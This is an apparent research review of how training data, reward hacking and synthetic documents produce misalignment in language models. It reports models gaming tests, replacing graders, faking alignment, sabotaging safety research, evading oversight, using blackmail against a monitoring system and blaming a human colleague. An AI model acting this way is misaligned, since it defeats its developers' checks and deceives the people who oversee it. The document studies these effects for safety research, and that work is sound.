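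The effect depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps of about 11 to 13 points, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weak gap when false statements replaced the dangerous advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either version, although the researchers tested these three on only 16 questions. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families mostly refused or became incoherent, and showed no consistent gap even with up to 128 demonstrations.

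The source of the advice also affected Grok much more than Gemini. Both models received an instruction to continue in the same style. Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2 percent of the time when the financial advice came from the assistant's own earlier turns, but only 1.0 percent of the time when a software tool returned the same advice. Gemini's rates were 52.4 and 44.8 percent.

Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of this. A model that obeys an instruction to imitate advice will give bad advice when the advice it imitates is bad, and not otherwise. This explanation works well for the versions with an explicit instruction, but less well for the demonstrations, which affected Gemini's answers to questions about philosophy and personal wishes without asking it to imitate anything. However, a prompt that ends with an empty space for the assistant's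 next reply is also a hint to continue the pattern.

### From prompts to training

All of these results come from prompting, so the models' weights did not change and each model would have behaved normally in a new conversation. The study therefore bears on training only by analogy, and there are reasons to doubt the analogy.

The same kind of material can affect a model differently in a prompt than in training. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on risky financial advice or extreme sports advice produced misaligned answers nearly 40 percent of the time, according to the *Peer Review File*. With 64 demonstrations of financial advice in its prompt, the same model gave no misaligned answers. The two studies used different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Betley and colleagues also saw no broad misalignment when they put their examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning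 on them.

A model can consult, assess or ignore a document extract in its prompt before it replies, but in training it learns to predict the extract. A document that has no effect in a prompt could therefore still have some effect when a model trains on it. Training on the documents about AI systems did affect results on tests that resembled those documents.

The natural next step would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on the advice as assistant replies and another copy on the same advice as quoted extracts. Until someone does this, the prompting results are a good reason to expect demonstrations to have the larger effect, but we can't use them to estimate how much larger.

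### Answers that the model knows are wrong

Liu and colleagues also tried false beliefs in place of dangerous advice. Gemini's misalignment rate was 16.4 points higher when the false statements were shown to it as an assistant's answers than when they appeared in documents. So an assistant's false answers may be enough to set off broader misbehaviour, even if they recommend nothing harmful.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, trivia, cooking questions and the rules of sports. For each subject, they instructed the model to write wrong answers in a confident tone, then to rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. They removed the instructions before training, leaving only ordinary questions with false answers. Another model rated how wrong each answer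 was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels.

In examples from a smaller Qwen model, the answer to the trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower was Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle level, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest. In mathematics, the lowest level contained careless slips and the highest contained nonsense.

After training on mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4 percent of the time at the lowest level and more than 60 percent at the highest. The other subjects followed the same pattern. Across the levels, the less the original model had believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlations were above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly and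 did not fall further as the answers got worse, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the misalignment.

The researchers used three ways of finding out what a trained model believed:

- They asked new questions and rated the wrongness of the answers that it wrote.
- They offered it the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, under the letters A to F, and recorded the probability that it gave to each letter. They moved the options around so that a preference for a particular letter would cancel out.
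- They applied a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. They scored it by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one.

Before training, the multiple-choice probabilities and the probe both rated wilder answers as less believable. After training, the model's written answers were about as wrong as those it had trained on, yet it still preferred the true answer when it saw the options side by side. The probe became worse at distinguishing the trained falsehoods from the truth, especially at the higher levels. The researchers call this disagreement among the measures "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

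### One false fact, told in two ways

Developers update models with individual facts, though they would not deliberately train a useful assistant on answers like the floating Eiffel Tower. Training a model on an update that contradicts what it has learned resembles training it on a falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore chose twelve facts that the original model clearly treated as true, and trained separate models to assert the opposite of each.

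Brexit was one of the twelve. The training set used 120 questions about Britain and Europe, which ranged from requests for pub-quiz questions to help with planning a weekend in Paris. None of them assumed a particular result for the 2016 referendum. The researchers had the model answer under three different instructions, which they again removed before training:

- In the true version, the instructions gave the real outcome and told the model that it knew this with complete confidence.
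- In the instructed-false version, they told the model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false.
- In the immersive-false version, they described a world in which Remain had won, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

Models trained on the true versions gave misaligned answers no more often than the original model, which shows that narrow training on one subject did not cause the problem by itself. Models trained on the instructed-false versions were more misaligned, by an amount that varied from fact to fact.

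To explain the variation, the researchers measured how much of the original belief had survived training:

surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of false statements) / spread of probe scores on unrelated text

A high value for surviving belief means the probe still rates the truth well above the falsehood. Zero means it rates them equally, and a negative value means it rates the falsehood higher. Among the instructed-false models, those that kept the truth internally while asserting the opposite were the most misaligned. Surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the AI Security Institute's.

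The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed version for all 12 facts on Betley's questions and for 11 of the 12 on the AI Security Institute's, where the two versions tied on a fact about mitochondria. Most of the immersive models had also come to believe the falsehood, as measured by the probe. Telling the model a coherent story seems to have replaced the old belief more fully than ordering it to give a false answer.

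Standard filters would have missed nearly all of the false-fact data. A safety classifier called Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge each flagged less than 3 percent of any false-fact dataset as harmful, but more than three quarters of the examples in datasets of bad medical and risky financial advice. Persona vectors (directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits) detected the falsehood but didn't show which version would cause more misalignment.

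### Does inconsistency cause the misalignment?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tentatively propose that conflict between what a model asserts and what it believes makes it misaligned. Their evidence is correlational, and with only about a dozen facts, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Pluto is an exception, since the model trained on a falsehood about it was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. When the researchers compare the two versions, they appear to leave Pluto out of the correlations, including the figure of 0.96.

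The two halves of the study also don't fit together very well. In the five-level experiment, misalignment rose as the probe became worse at telling the truth from the trained falsehoods, but in the single-fact experiment, it was highest where the probe could still tell them apart. If surviving belief, as the probe measures it, caused misalignment, both results should point in the same direction. The researchers can describe each pattern as an inconsistency only by comparing the probe with multiple-choice answers in one experiment and with written answers in the other, and an explanation that flexible is hard to refute.

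A simpler explanation is that an obvious falsehood is stronger evidence of bad intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest but fallible assistant would place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid once in a thousand answers, and a deliberately misleading one once in twenty. That answer multiplies the odds of the misleading persona by 50. If the honest assistant would place the tower in the Gulf of Mexico once in a million answers, and the misleading one once in a thousand, that answer multiplies the odds by 1,000. On this account, misalignment should rise as the training answers become more obviously false, even if the model has no inner conflict after training.

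The same explanation could cover the single facts. A familiar truth, such as which ocean is the largest, is hard to train out of a model, and an assistant that denies it is unlikely to have made an honest mistake. Familiarity would then make a model more likely both to keep the true belief and to become misaligned, without either causing the other. Consistent with this, the gap between the instructed and immersive versions was among the widest for the largest ocean and almost disappeared for some recent political events and a Nobel Prize.

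Betley and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that also complicates this explanation. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, the reverse of the result with the five levels. The two findings may be compatible. A subtle flaw in medical advice can still look like an attempt to harm someone, while a glaring one can look like a joke. A small arithmetic error looks like neither. If so, errors matter mainly because of what they suggest about the speaker.

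The two framings are hard to compare because they differ in more than belief. At the same level of surviving belief, the instructed models were still more misaligned than the immersive ones, so belief cannot explain the whole difference, at least as the probe measures it.

One possibility is that the answers carry traces of the instructions that produced them. The instructed-false answers came from a model told to mislead, and the immersive answers from a model told that the story was true. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, removed those with bad associations and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. Something similar may have happened with the false facts, although the first model in that experiment was misaligned through training and not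 merely following an instruction.

A simple classifier that counted words found some sign of such traces, telling instructed from immersive answers 89 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 60 percent on a fact new to it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so most of the difference it found was specific to each fact. But a word count might miss whatever affects the model, since the number lists also looked harmless. The researchers could test this by having people, or an unrelated model with no instruction to mislead, write answers that contain the same falsehoods.

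A more direct test of the inconsistency account would change only what the model believes. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents until it believed that Remain had won, then train both that copy and the original on the same false answers. If inconsistency causes misalignment, the copy that believed the falsehood should be less affected. If the wording of the answers matters, both should become misaligned. Under the persona explanation, that copy should also be less affected, because an honest assistant with that belief would give those answers, so this test alone would not separate the persona explanation from the inconsistency account.

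### Topic, speaker, purpose and truth

The topic of the training data is the weakest explanation for the spread of misbehaviour. The same insecure code had a broad effect in one set of conversations and almost none in another, and the same financial advice affected Gemini in one format but not another. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems, which mention nothing harmful, made a model misaligned more than 60 percent of the time. Filtering only for dangerous subjects would remove plenty of harmless text and miss some of the data that caused the most misbehaviour.

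The speaker matters more, but having the assistant speak isn't enough. Assistants spoke in the educational code conversations and in the true versions of the twelve facts, and neither had much effect. A log of an assistant's bad advice also had little effect on Gemini without an invitation to continue. The assistant's role seems to make a text relevant to the model's own conduct, and other features then determine what the model learns from it.

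Of those features, purpose has the best support. The educational control changed almost nothing except the apparent reason for the code, and it reduced misalignment on ordinary questions nearly to zero. Purpose may also explain much of the effect of falsehood, since an assistant that confidently says something it should know is wrong seems to be trying to mislead. This reading is an inference from several studies. Researchers have not yet varied purpose and truth separately in one experiment, for example by comparing an assistant that lies to a user with one that writes the same false answers for a quiz about common mistakes.

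Whether a statement is true probably matters somewhat in itself, because a false statement can change what a model believes even when it reveals nothing about the speaker. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught all their facts through an assistant's answers and did not try synthetic documents, so their results cover only what an assistant asserts, not false text in general. In Liu's experiment, false statements presented as documents left Gemini almost unaffected, but they were given in a prompt and not used for training.

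A true article on antifreeze poisoning has a harmful topic but none of the other properties. No assistant is speaking, the author isn't trying to mislead the reader, and the statements are correct. These experiments therefore give no reason to expect that training on such an article would make an assistant broadly misaligned, although none of them tested this.

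## Knowing about cheating and being rewarded for it

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Suppose a program scores a model's code by running a few tests. The model can get full marks with code that solves the problem or with code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Anthropic describes the wider category, specification gaming, as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit.

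This kind of cheating suits the question because researchers can separate the effect of information from the effect of reward. They can train a model on documents about cheating and test its conduct, then train it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earns reward and test it again. If the model's conduct gets worse only after the reinforcement learning, the documents alone were not enough to change it.

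Reinforcement learning might also give a model a real objective that its developers did not intend, such as doing whatever raises its score. But a model can also cheat out of habit, without any idea of what a score is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult test as one to skip.

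### Documents about an assistant that cheats

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported early results from Anthropic on the effect of documents alone, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had a language model write two collections of articles and reports. In one, Claude aims above all to do what the user intends and never reward hacks. In the other, Claude aims above all to maximise its reward and cheats whenever it can. The documents discuss cheating without demonstrating it. Words related to cheating are about equally common in both collections, so a difference between models trained on them is unlikely to come from the topic.

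These documents describe AI misbehaviour rather than presenting neutral facts about cheating. They also attribute an objective to Claude, so training on them tests whether a model adopts an objective that its training text assigns to it.

The researchers trained several pretrained models on one collection or the other and gave them office tasks that tempted them to cheat. In one task, the model had to list possible donors to a political campaign and was told that only the number of names and their wealth would count. Padding the list with people who had no apparent interest in donating counted as reward hacking. In the prompt, the researchers asked for private notes before each answer and promised that nobody overseeing the model would see them. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model cheated and of notes in which it reasoned about maximising reward, for an experimental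 model called XL and a pretrained version of Claude Haiku.

| Model and documents | Cheating | Reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| XL, no documents | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| XL, Claude never cheats | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| XL, Claude always cheats | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| Haiku, no documents | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Haiku, Claude never cheats | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Haiku, Claude always cheats | 7.2 | 4.5 |

Documents about a cheating Claude nearly doubled the rate of cheating in both models, and most of the change came within roughly the first 59 million tokens. Another model in the series, L, did not cheat more after the same training, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. Some of the criteria for cheating were also vague. One counted needlessly pretentious language, which an honest model might well use.

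The notes changed more than the answers did. Even the documents about an honest Claude made the models reason about reward more often, probably because some of these documents present following the user's intent as the best way to get reward. The subject matter therefore partly explains the extra reasoning about reward, but whether the models cheated more or less depended on what the documents claimed about Claude.

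Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctly formatted answers. The model trained on documents about a cheating Claude was more deceptive than the others and agreed more often with users' political views. It tried to replace the test that scored its code in 0.09 percent of coding tasks, compared with 0.02 percent for the model without documents. It was the only model that succeeded, in 0.03 percent of cases.

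More realistic post-training removed the worst of this. The researchers tried versions of supervised fine-tuning on conversations and of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies:

- Attempts to replace the test fell to zero, or to a rate indistinguishable from zero, after every method.
- The extra deception also disappeared, except after one version of reinforcement learning, where 1.5 percent of cases showed deceptive reasoning instead of 0.1 percent.
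- A slight increase in ordinary cheating remained after every method, though some of these increases may be due to chance.
- The benefit of documents about an honest Claude survived reinforcement learning but not supervised fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more of the documents' effect because the model learns from its own attempts, which the documents have already influenced. Baines and colleagues found the opposite order in their ship-crew experiment, where the documents lost most of their effect after reinforcement learning. The behavior that later training rewards may matter more than the training method.

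A follow-up experiment suggests that some of the effect was dormant. After supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness alone, all the models reasoned about reward very little. The researchers then trained them on tasks where the grader accepted both honest and cheating solutions. All the models cheated more after this, including those trained on documents about an honest Claude. But the models trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. As with the chatbot that prefers words beginning with a vowel, the documents affected what the model learned from later training.

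Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They trained the models on each collection three times over at the end of pretraining, which made the claims in the documents far more prominent than anything a model would normally read about itself. This training also made the models somewhat less capable.

### Documents about the cheats, followed by practice

Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a pretrained model on documents about three ways to cheat on coding tests: ending the program before the tests can run, making an answer count as equal to anything, and changing the test report to "passed". They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process, in which those cheats worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, describe it in *(Some) Natural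 Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding. It pretended to accept its training, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. In the main experiment, the documents about cheating had not raised the model's average misalignment score, according to Golechha and colleagues. Misalignment rose only when the model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

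This result depends on the choice of documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) points out that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several document collections, mixed with ordinary text in several proportions, and avoided an initial rise in misalignment with one particular collection diluted to 1 percent of the mixture. More concentrated documents, or documents with a different slant, can raise misalignment before the model cheats.

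In their own experiment, Golechha and colleagues trained four open models on about 70,000 undiluted documents. The models were Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. Asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned the specific cheats 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the originals. But when given coding tasks where the cheats would have worked, with no hints or encouragement, the trained models almost never used them. The researchers conclude that the models knew about the cheats but still lacked the propensity to use them.

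That is the closest result so far to the missing direct test. The documents focused on how the cheats work, and the researchers did not set out to portray cheating as good or evil. The models learned the facts, but their cheating barely changed.

Other conduct did change in some of the models. Before any reinforcement learning, the average misalignment score had risen significantly in the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models, but not in the two smaller ones. This may differ from Anthropic's result because the documents were not diluted with other training data. Documents about a technical form of cheating can therefore affect conduct on unrelated questions, at least when a model trains on nothing else for a while.

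During the reinforcement learning that followed, both Olmo models learned to cheat using what they had read, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The larger Olmo model became significantly more misaligned than a copy trained the same way with the cheats disabled. One run of the smaller Olmo model had the highest overall misalignment score, 12.8 percent, but its comparison copy had also become more misaligned, so it is less certain that cheating was the cause. Most of the increase in that run came from one scenario, in which a trading assistant can gain influence by inventing a legal violation and blaming it on a human colleague. The model did this 65 percent of the time.

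### A belief that cheating is acceptable

MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misalignment with inoculation prompts that presented cheating as acceptable, although the model still learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief could replace the prompt. If cheating spreads into other misconduct because the model regards cheating as wrong, a model that regards cheating as good should be safe to train on tasks where it will cheat.

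The researchers wrote roughly 56,000 documents describing a world where developers value reward hacking because it exposes faults in their tests. One, a magazine article dated 2035, opens with a real program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. The program circled to collect bonus points and never finished the race. The article then explains how engineers learned to welcome such behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open chat model, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

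The reinforcement learning used 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so a correct solution would fail and cheating would pass. Some copies of the model trained on a version of the environment with the cheats blocked. The misalignment score was the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. The other two came from the trading assistant scenario and a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that monitors its internal activity.

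Without the documents, misalignment rose as the model began to cheat. In some runs, the model trained on the same problems, with the same description of the cheats in every prompt, but never discovered that cheating worked. Misalignment did not rise comparably in these runs, so reading about the cheats was not enough to cause the rise. Models trained with the cheats blocked did not show the rise either, so the most likely cause is cheating itself, rather than some hidden difference between the runs where the model discovered cheating and those where it didn't.

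The documents appeared to instil the intended belief. The trained model described reward hacking favourably, applied this belief in related tasks, and mostly kept it when told to doubt it or when another model argued against it. When shown examples of the cheating answers that reinforcement learning would reward, it judged them more favourably than the original model did.

However, the belief did not make the models less misaligned. After learning to cheat, the models with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and those without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with inoculation prompts scored about the same as runs that had never cheated. Each group had only four or five runs, but the scores of the two cheating groups did not overlap.

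Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of misconduct in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and diluting them to 1 percent of the training text did not help. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and they note that critics have found this kind of scenario unrealistic. If it is left out, the scores are as follows:

| Stage | No documents | Documents approving of cheating |
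|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After learning to cheat | 0.298 | 0.432 |

With the cheats blocked, the model trained on the documents reached only 0.334 after reinforcement learning. The cheating itself therefore accounts for about 0.1 of that model's final score when the cheats were available, roughly three times the increase from the documents alone. The table also shows that misalignment spread little in the ordinary model once the blackmail scenario was excluded.

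### Why the belief did not protect

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character. Pretraining text runs to hundreds of billions of words or more, much of it written by people who disapprove of cheating. Training on 200 million tokens of documents may be enough to change the model's statements about cheating without breaking that link. The documents might even have strengthened the link by leading the model to associate reward hacking with AI safety.

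To see whether documents could affect later learning at all, the researchers wrote another 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems which cheat also tend to judge actions purely by their results. The original model did not seem to make this link. Neither training on the documents alone nor learning to cheat alone made the model argue that way much about ethical problems, but a model that had both kinds of training did so substantially more often. So a belief can influence what else a model learns when training rewards a particular act. The change here was in the style of moral argument, which is not an objective, but the same process could in principle attach an objective to an act.

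A simpler reason for the failure may be that the documents praise AI systems that find a loophole and tell their developers about it, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using a loophole to pass, whether or not it told anyone. A model could believe the magazine article and still regard undisclosed cheating as dishonest. The model's more favorable view of its own cheating answers counts against this explanation, but Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better.

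The belief may also have been inactive when the model cheated. An inoculation prompt is in front of the model each time it cheats, whereas the model has to apply a belief from training to a coding problem that does not mention it. In early experiments with similar documents, Højmark and colleagues found that models reliably stated the new facts when asked but often failed to use them in tasks.

Inoculation prompting does not always work either. When Golechha and colleagues tried it on the smaller Olmo model, they found no clear benefit, and the highest rates of misconduct in the two scenarios came from runs with inoculation prompts. They suspect that some open models have only a weak association between cheating and immorality to begin with. If so, what a model has read about cheating matters a great deal, because it determines how strongly the model associates its own cheating with having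 a bad character. Researchers could test this by filtering discussions of reward hacking out of the pretraining data and then rewarding the model for reward hacking, but none of these experiments did so.

### Reward as an objective

A model that has learned to cheat does not necessarily have reward as its objective. Turner proposed a test for this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, using the example of an agent that receives reward for eating pizza. He would call the agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. An agent whose objective was pizza would make the opposite choice, even though both agents would have behaved the same in training.

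One of Højmark and colleagues' examples comes close to this test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, describes a user asking a model for a random odd number while stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity. A prompt like that can also make a model suspect a test, so they needed a way to change the model's beliefs without stating them in the prompt.

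They used synthetic documents in pairs. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. Another copy read the reverse. The reversal matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, and adopt the style in order to please them. The documents described what each party wanted and avoided describing how AI systems respond, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The measure was

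grader gap = logit R(grader wants f, other party does not) − logit R(other party wants f, grader does not)

where f is some feature of the model's behaviour and R is how often it appears. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

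The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The documents described the grader as wanting the task done at any cost and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, grader wants the task done (%) | Broke the promise, grader wants honesty (%) |
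|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

These rates give a grader gap of about 0.7 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one. The late snapshot had broken its promise almost as often before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded dishonesty hardly changed its behavior. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

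The separation between belief and desire describes these results well. Both snapshots were trained on the same documents, but the beliefs had far more influence on the later one, which had been through more reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues examined whether the later snapshot had learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often, and found that neither explained the change. The results also changed little in the comparisons without a grader, which makes a general improvement in learning from documents less likely.

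By the standard set at the beginning, this is better evidence of an objective than anything in the document experiments. The model changed its means when its beliefs about the grader changed, and it broke a promise or went against its developers' wishes to get the result. But the increase was smaller and less certain on some of the coding tests. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. For the model trained to please users, the method gave the wrong answer on three of four tests, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

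Training that specifically rewards cheating can widen the gap. For one coding feature, Højmark and colleagues found that it rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat, and from 2 to 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5. But a model can learn to seek reward without becoming generally malicious. When researchers rewarded these two base models for cheating on varied coding tasks, without documents or hints on how to cheat, both learned to cheat but showed almost no misconduct where no score was at stake. They seemed to have learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, and they often failed to look for a new trick when an unfamiliar task needed one.

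Anthropic studied a stronger case in 2026. It used large-scale reinforcement learning to train an Opus-sized model on 80 environments from its own training process that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model would break security rules and evade oversight when that could raise its score. The original model never carried out unauthorised attacks in those simulations, so the rewarded cheating is a plausible cause.

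This model's behaviour fits an objective better than a habit. It carried out long sequences of actions, tried different routes to a high score, and wrote in its reasoning about satisfying the grader. Anthropic's researchers conclude that it seeks reward on the current task. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond that task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats the desire for a high reward on the current task as the classic form of reward-seeking, but argues that similar motives are at least as plausible. For instance, a model that wanted to pass the test but did not care about reward itself would have behaved much the same in most of these simulations.

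Ordinary chat does not reveal the model's objective. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or nothing to gain by misbehaving, and the researchers found it very hard to detect a problem with standard behavioural tests. The insecure-code models of Betley and colleagues, by contrast, gave alarming answers to casual questions but showed no consistent aim. A developer who relied on the usual chat questions would therefore reject the insecure-code models and might release the model that pursues a high score.

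## Choice tests that separate a motive from a stated rule

Anthropic's reward-seeking model looked aligned in ordinary chat, where it had no score to gain. To find out what a model pursues, researchers need situations where different objectives lead to different actions. A shopkeeper who gives regular customers the right change may be honest, or may only want them to come back. Watching him serve a tourist who can't count the local coins would tell us more.

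### How a choice test works

A choice test starts with two objectives that could each explain a model's behaviour so far. Researchers look for cases in which the objectives recommend different actions, vary what the model must give up to serve each one, and check which objective better predicts its choices. Suppose a model has to choose between a supplier that a fairness rule favours and a cheaper one. A simple description of its choices is

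logit Pr(fair supplier) = a − b · (extra cost of the fair supplier)

If a model follows only the rule, a is large and b is near zero, and the reverse is true if it follows only price. If both numbers are well above zero, the model weighs the rule against the price and switches suppliers when the extra cost exceeds a/b. Researchers also shuffle the order of the options, because a model that always picks the first supplier listed might otherwise appear to favor fairness.

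By the definition of an objective given earlier, the best evidence of one is that a model changes its methods and makes sacrifices to reach the same outcome. It would also suggest an objective rather than a habit of output if the preference transferred to situations that differ from the training examples in wording, layout and subject, since habits tend to fade as situations become less like those examples. Surviving further training would be weaker evidence, because people can lose aims they really had and can keep habits for life.

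The test also has to distinguish the two objectives. An early version of the ship-crew experiment by Baines and colleagues did not fully do this, because its rules sometimes left several crews tied. The models broke ties by choosing the cheapest crew, so even a model that always followed the rules looked partly driven by profit. The researchers rewrote the rules so that they always picked exactly one crew. They also adjusted the prices until a model with no relevant midtraining chose each way about equally often, so that midtraining could shift the choices in either direction.

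### A charter and a profit motive

In the final version, called Dispatch, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The clerk's motive could be either to follow a charter or to maximize profit. Under the charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The clerk must choose the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three more rules break ties. None of the charter's rules involve money. The client's payment is fixed, so the most profitable crew is the one with the lowest total quote.

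Baines and colleagues midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text. Each copy then went through ordinary instruction training and was fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In one example, only a crew called Kest is skilled enough for the voyage, and Kest is also the cheapest. The assistant names Kest without giving a reason, so the example fits both motives equally well.

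In the test cases, the charter required a crew that was not the cheapest. The table shows how often, in percent, each copy chose the charter's crew and the cheapest crew. The other answers named a different crew or were unreadable. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 percent) with examples that openly favoured one motive.

| Midtraining text | Ambiguous examples only (charter / profit) | With 2% profit examples (charter / profit) | With 2% charter examples (charter / profit) |
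|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples, which fitted both motives, the charter copy followed its documents 90 percent of the time and the profit copy followed its own 92 percent of the time. The fine-tuning examples were identical, so the documents probably determined which motive each copy learned from them.

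The 164 opposing examples cut these figures to 13 and 46 percent. The paper calls this a reversal in both directions, but the profit copy still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew. The copy with unrelated midtraining followed the charter 77 percent of the time after the same 164 examples, so the profit documents still had a considerable effect. The charter documents had a much smaller remaining effect, leaving the charter copy at 13 percent compared with 5 percent for the copy without them. Increasing charter midtraining from 190 million to 1 billion tokens raised the charter copy's figure only to 17 percent.

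The 164 examples made up two percent of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only ones that distinguished between the motives. The result is therefore better described as a few clear demonstrations outweighing tens of thousands of documents. This fits the earlier evidence that demonstrations have more influence than descriptions when the two conflict.

In another mixture, 10 percent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 percent favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the documents' effect disappeared, which is harder to explain. If the model simply added up evidence for two possible characters, the opposing examples should have cancelled out and the documents should have determined its choices. Perhaps the model learned instead that clerks follow no consistent motive, which would fit such a mixture better than either character.

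### What the charter copies said

The two charter copies looked alike in chat when they were quizzed about the charter or asked to explain how they would choose a crew. They also looked alike on everyday questions that set a rule against profit, such as whether to order from a supplier that a fairness policy favours or from a cheaper one. A developer who relied on these questions would not have noticed that one copy usually ignored the charter when it assigned crews.

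Lack of skill is unlikely to explain this, because the copy trained only on ambiguous examples applied the same rules 90 percent of the time. Recall may still have been a problem in other models. When Baines and colleagues reminded versions of Gemma 3 27B to follow the charter by name alone, the models did not follow it noticeably more often, but putting the full rules in the prompt did help. A model that can recite a rule when asked may fail to recall it during a task, and this looks the same as having no motive to follow the rule.

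### Price and missing rules

In the main test, the charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew on average. The researchers then fixed the price ratio at various levels. As the price of the charter's crew rose, the charter copy trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew at about the same rate. After training on the 2 percent of profit examples, the copy became much more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often when following it was expensive.

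The opposing examples increased b in the formula above. Some of that increase may have come from the difficulty of spotting a small difference in total price when each quote has several components. Also, an imaginary shipping firm paid the price, and nothing in the experiment gave the clerk a reason to want the money itself. Choosing an expensive crew is therefore weaker evidence of an objective than giving up something the model had learned to pursue.

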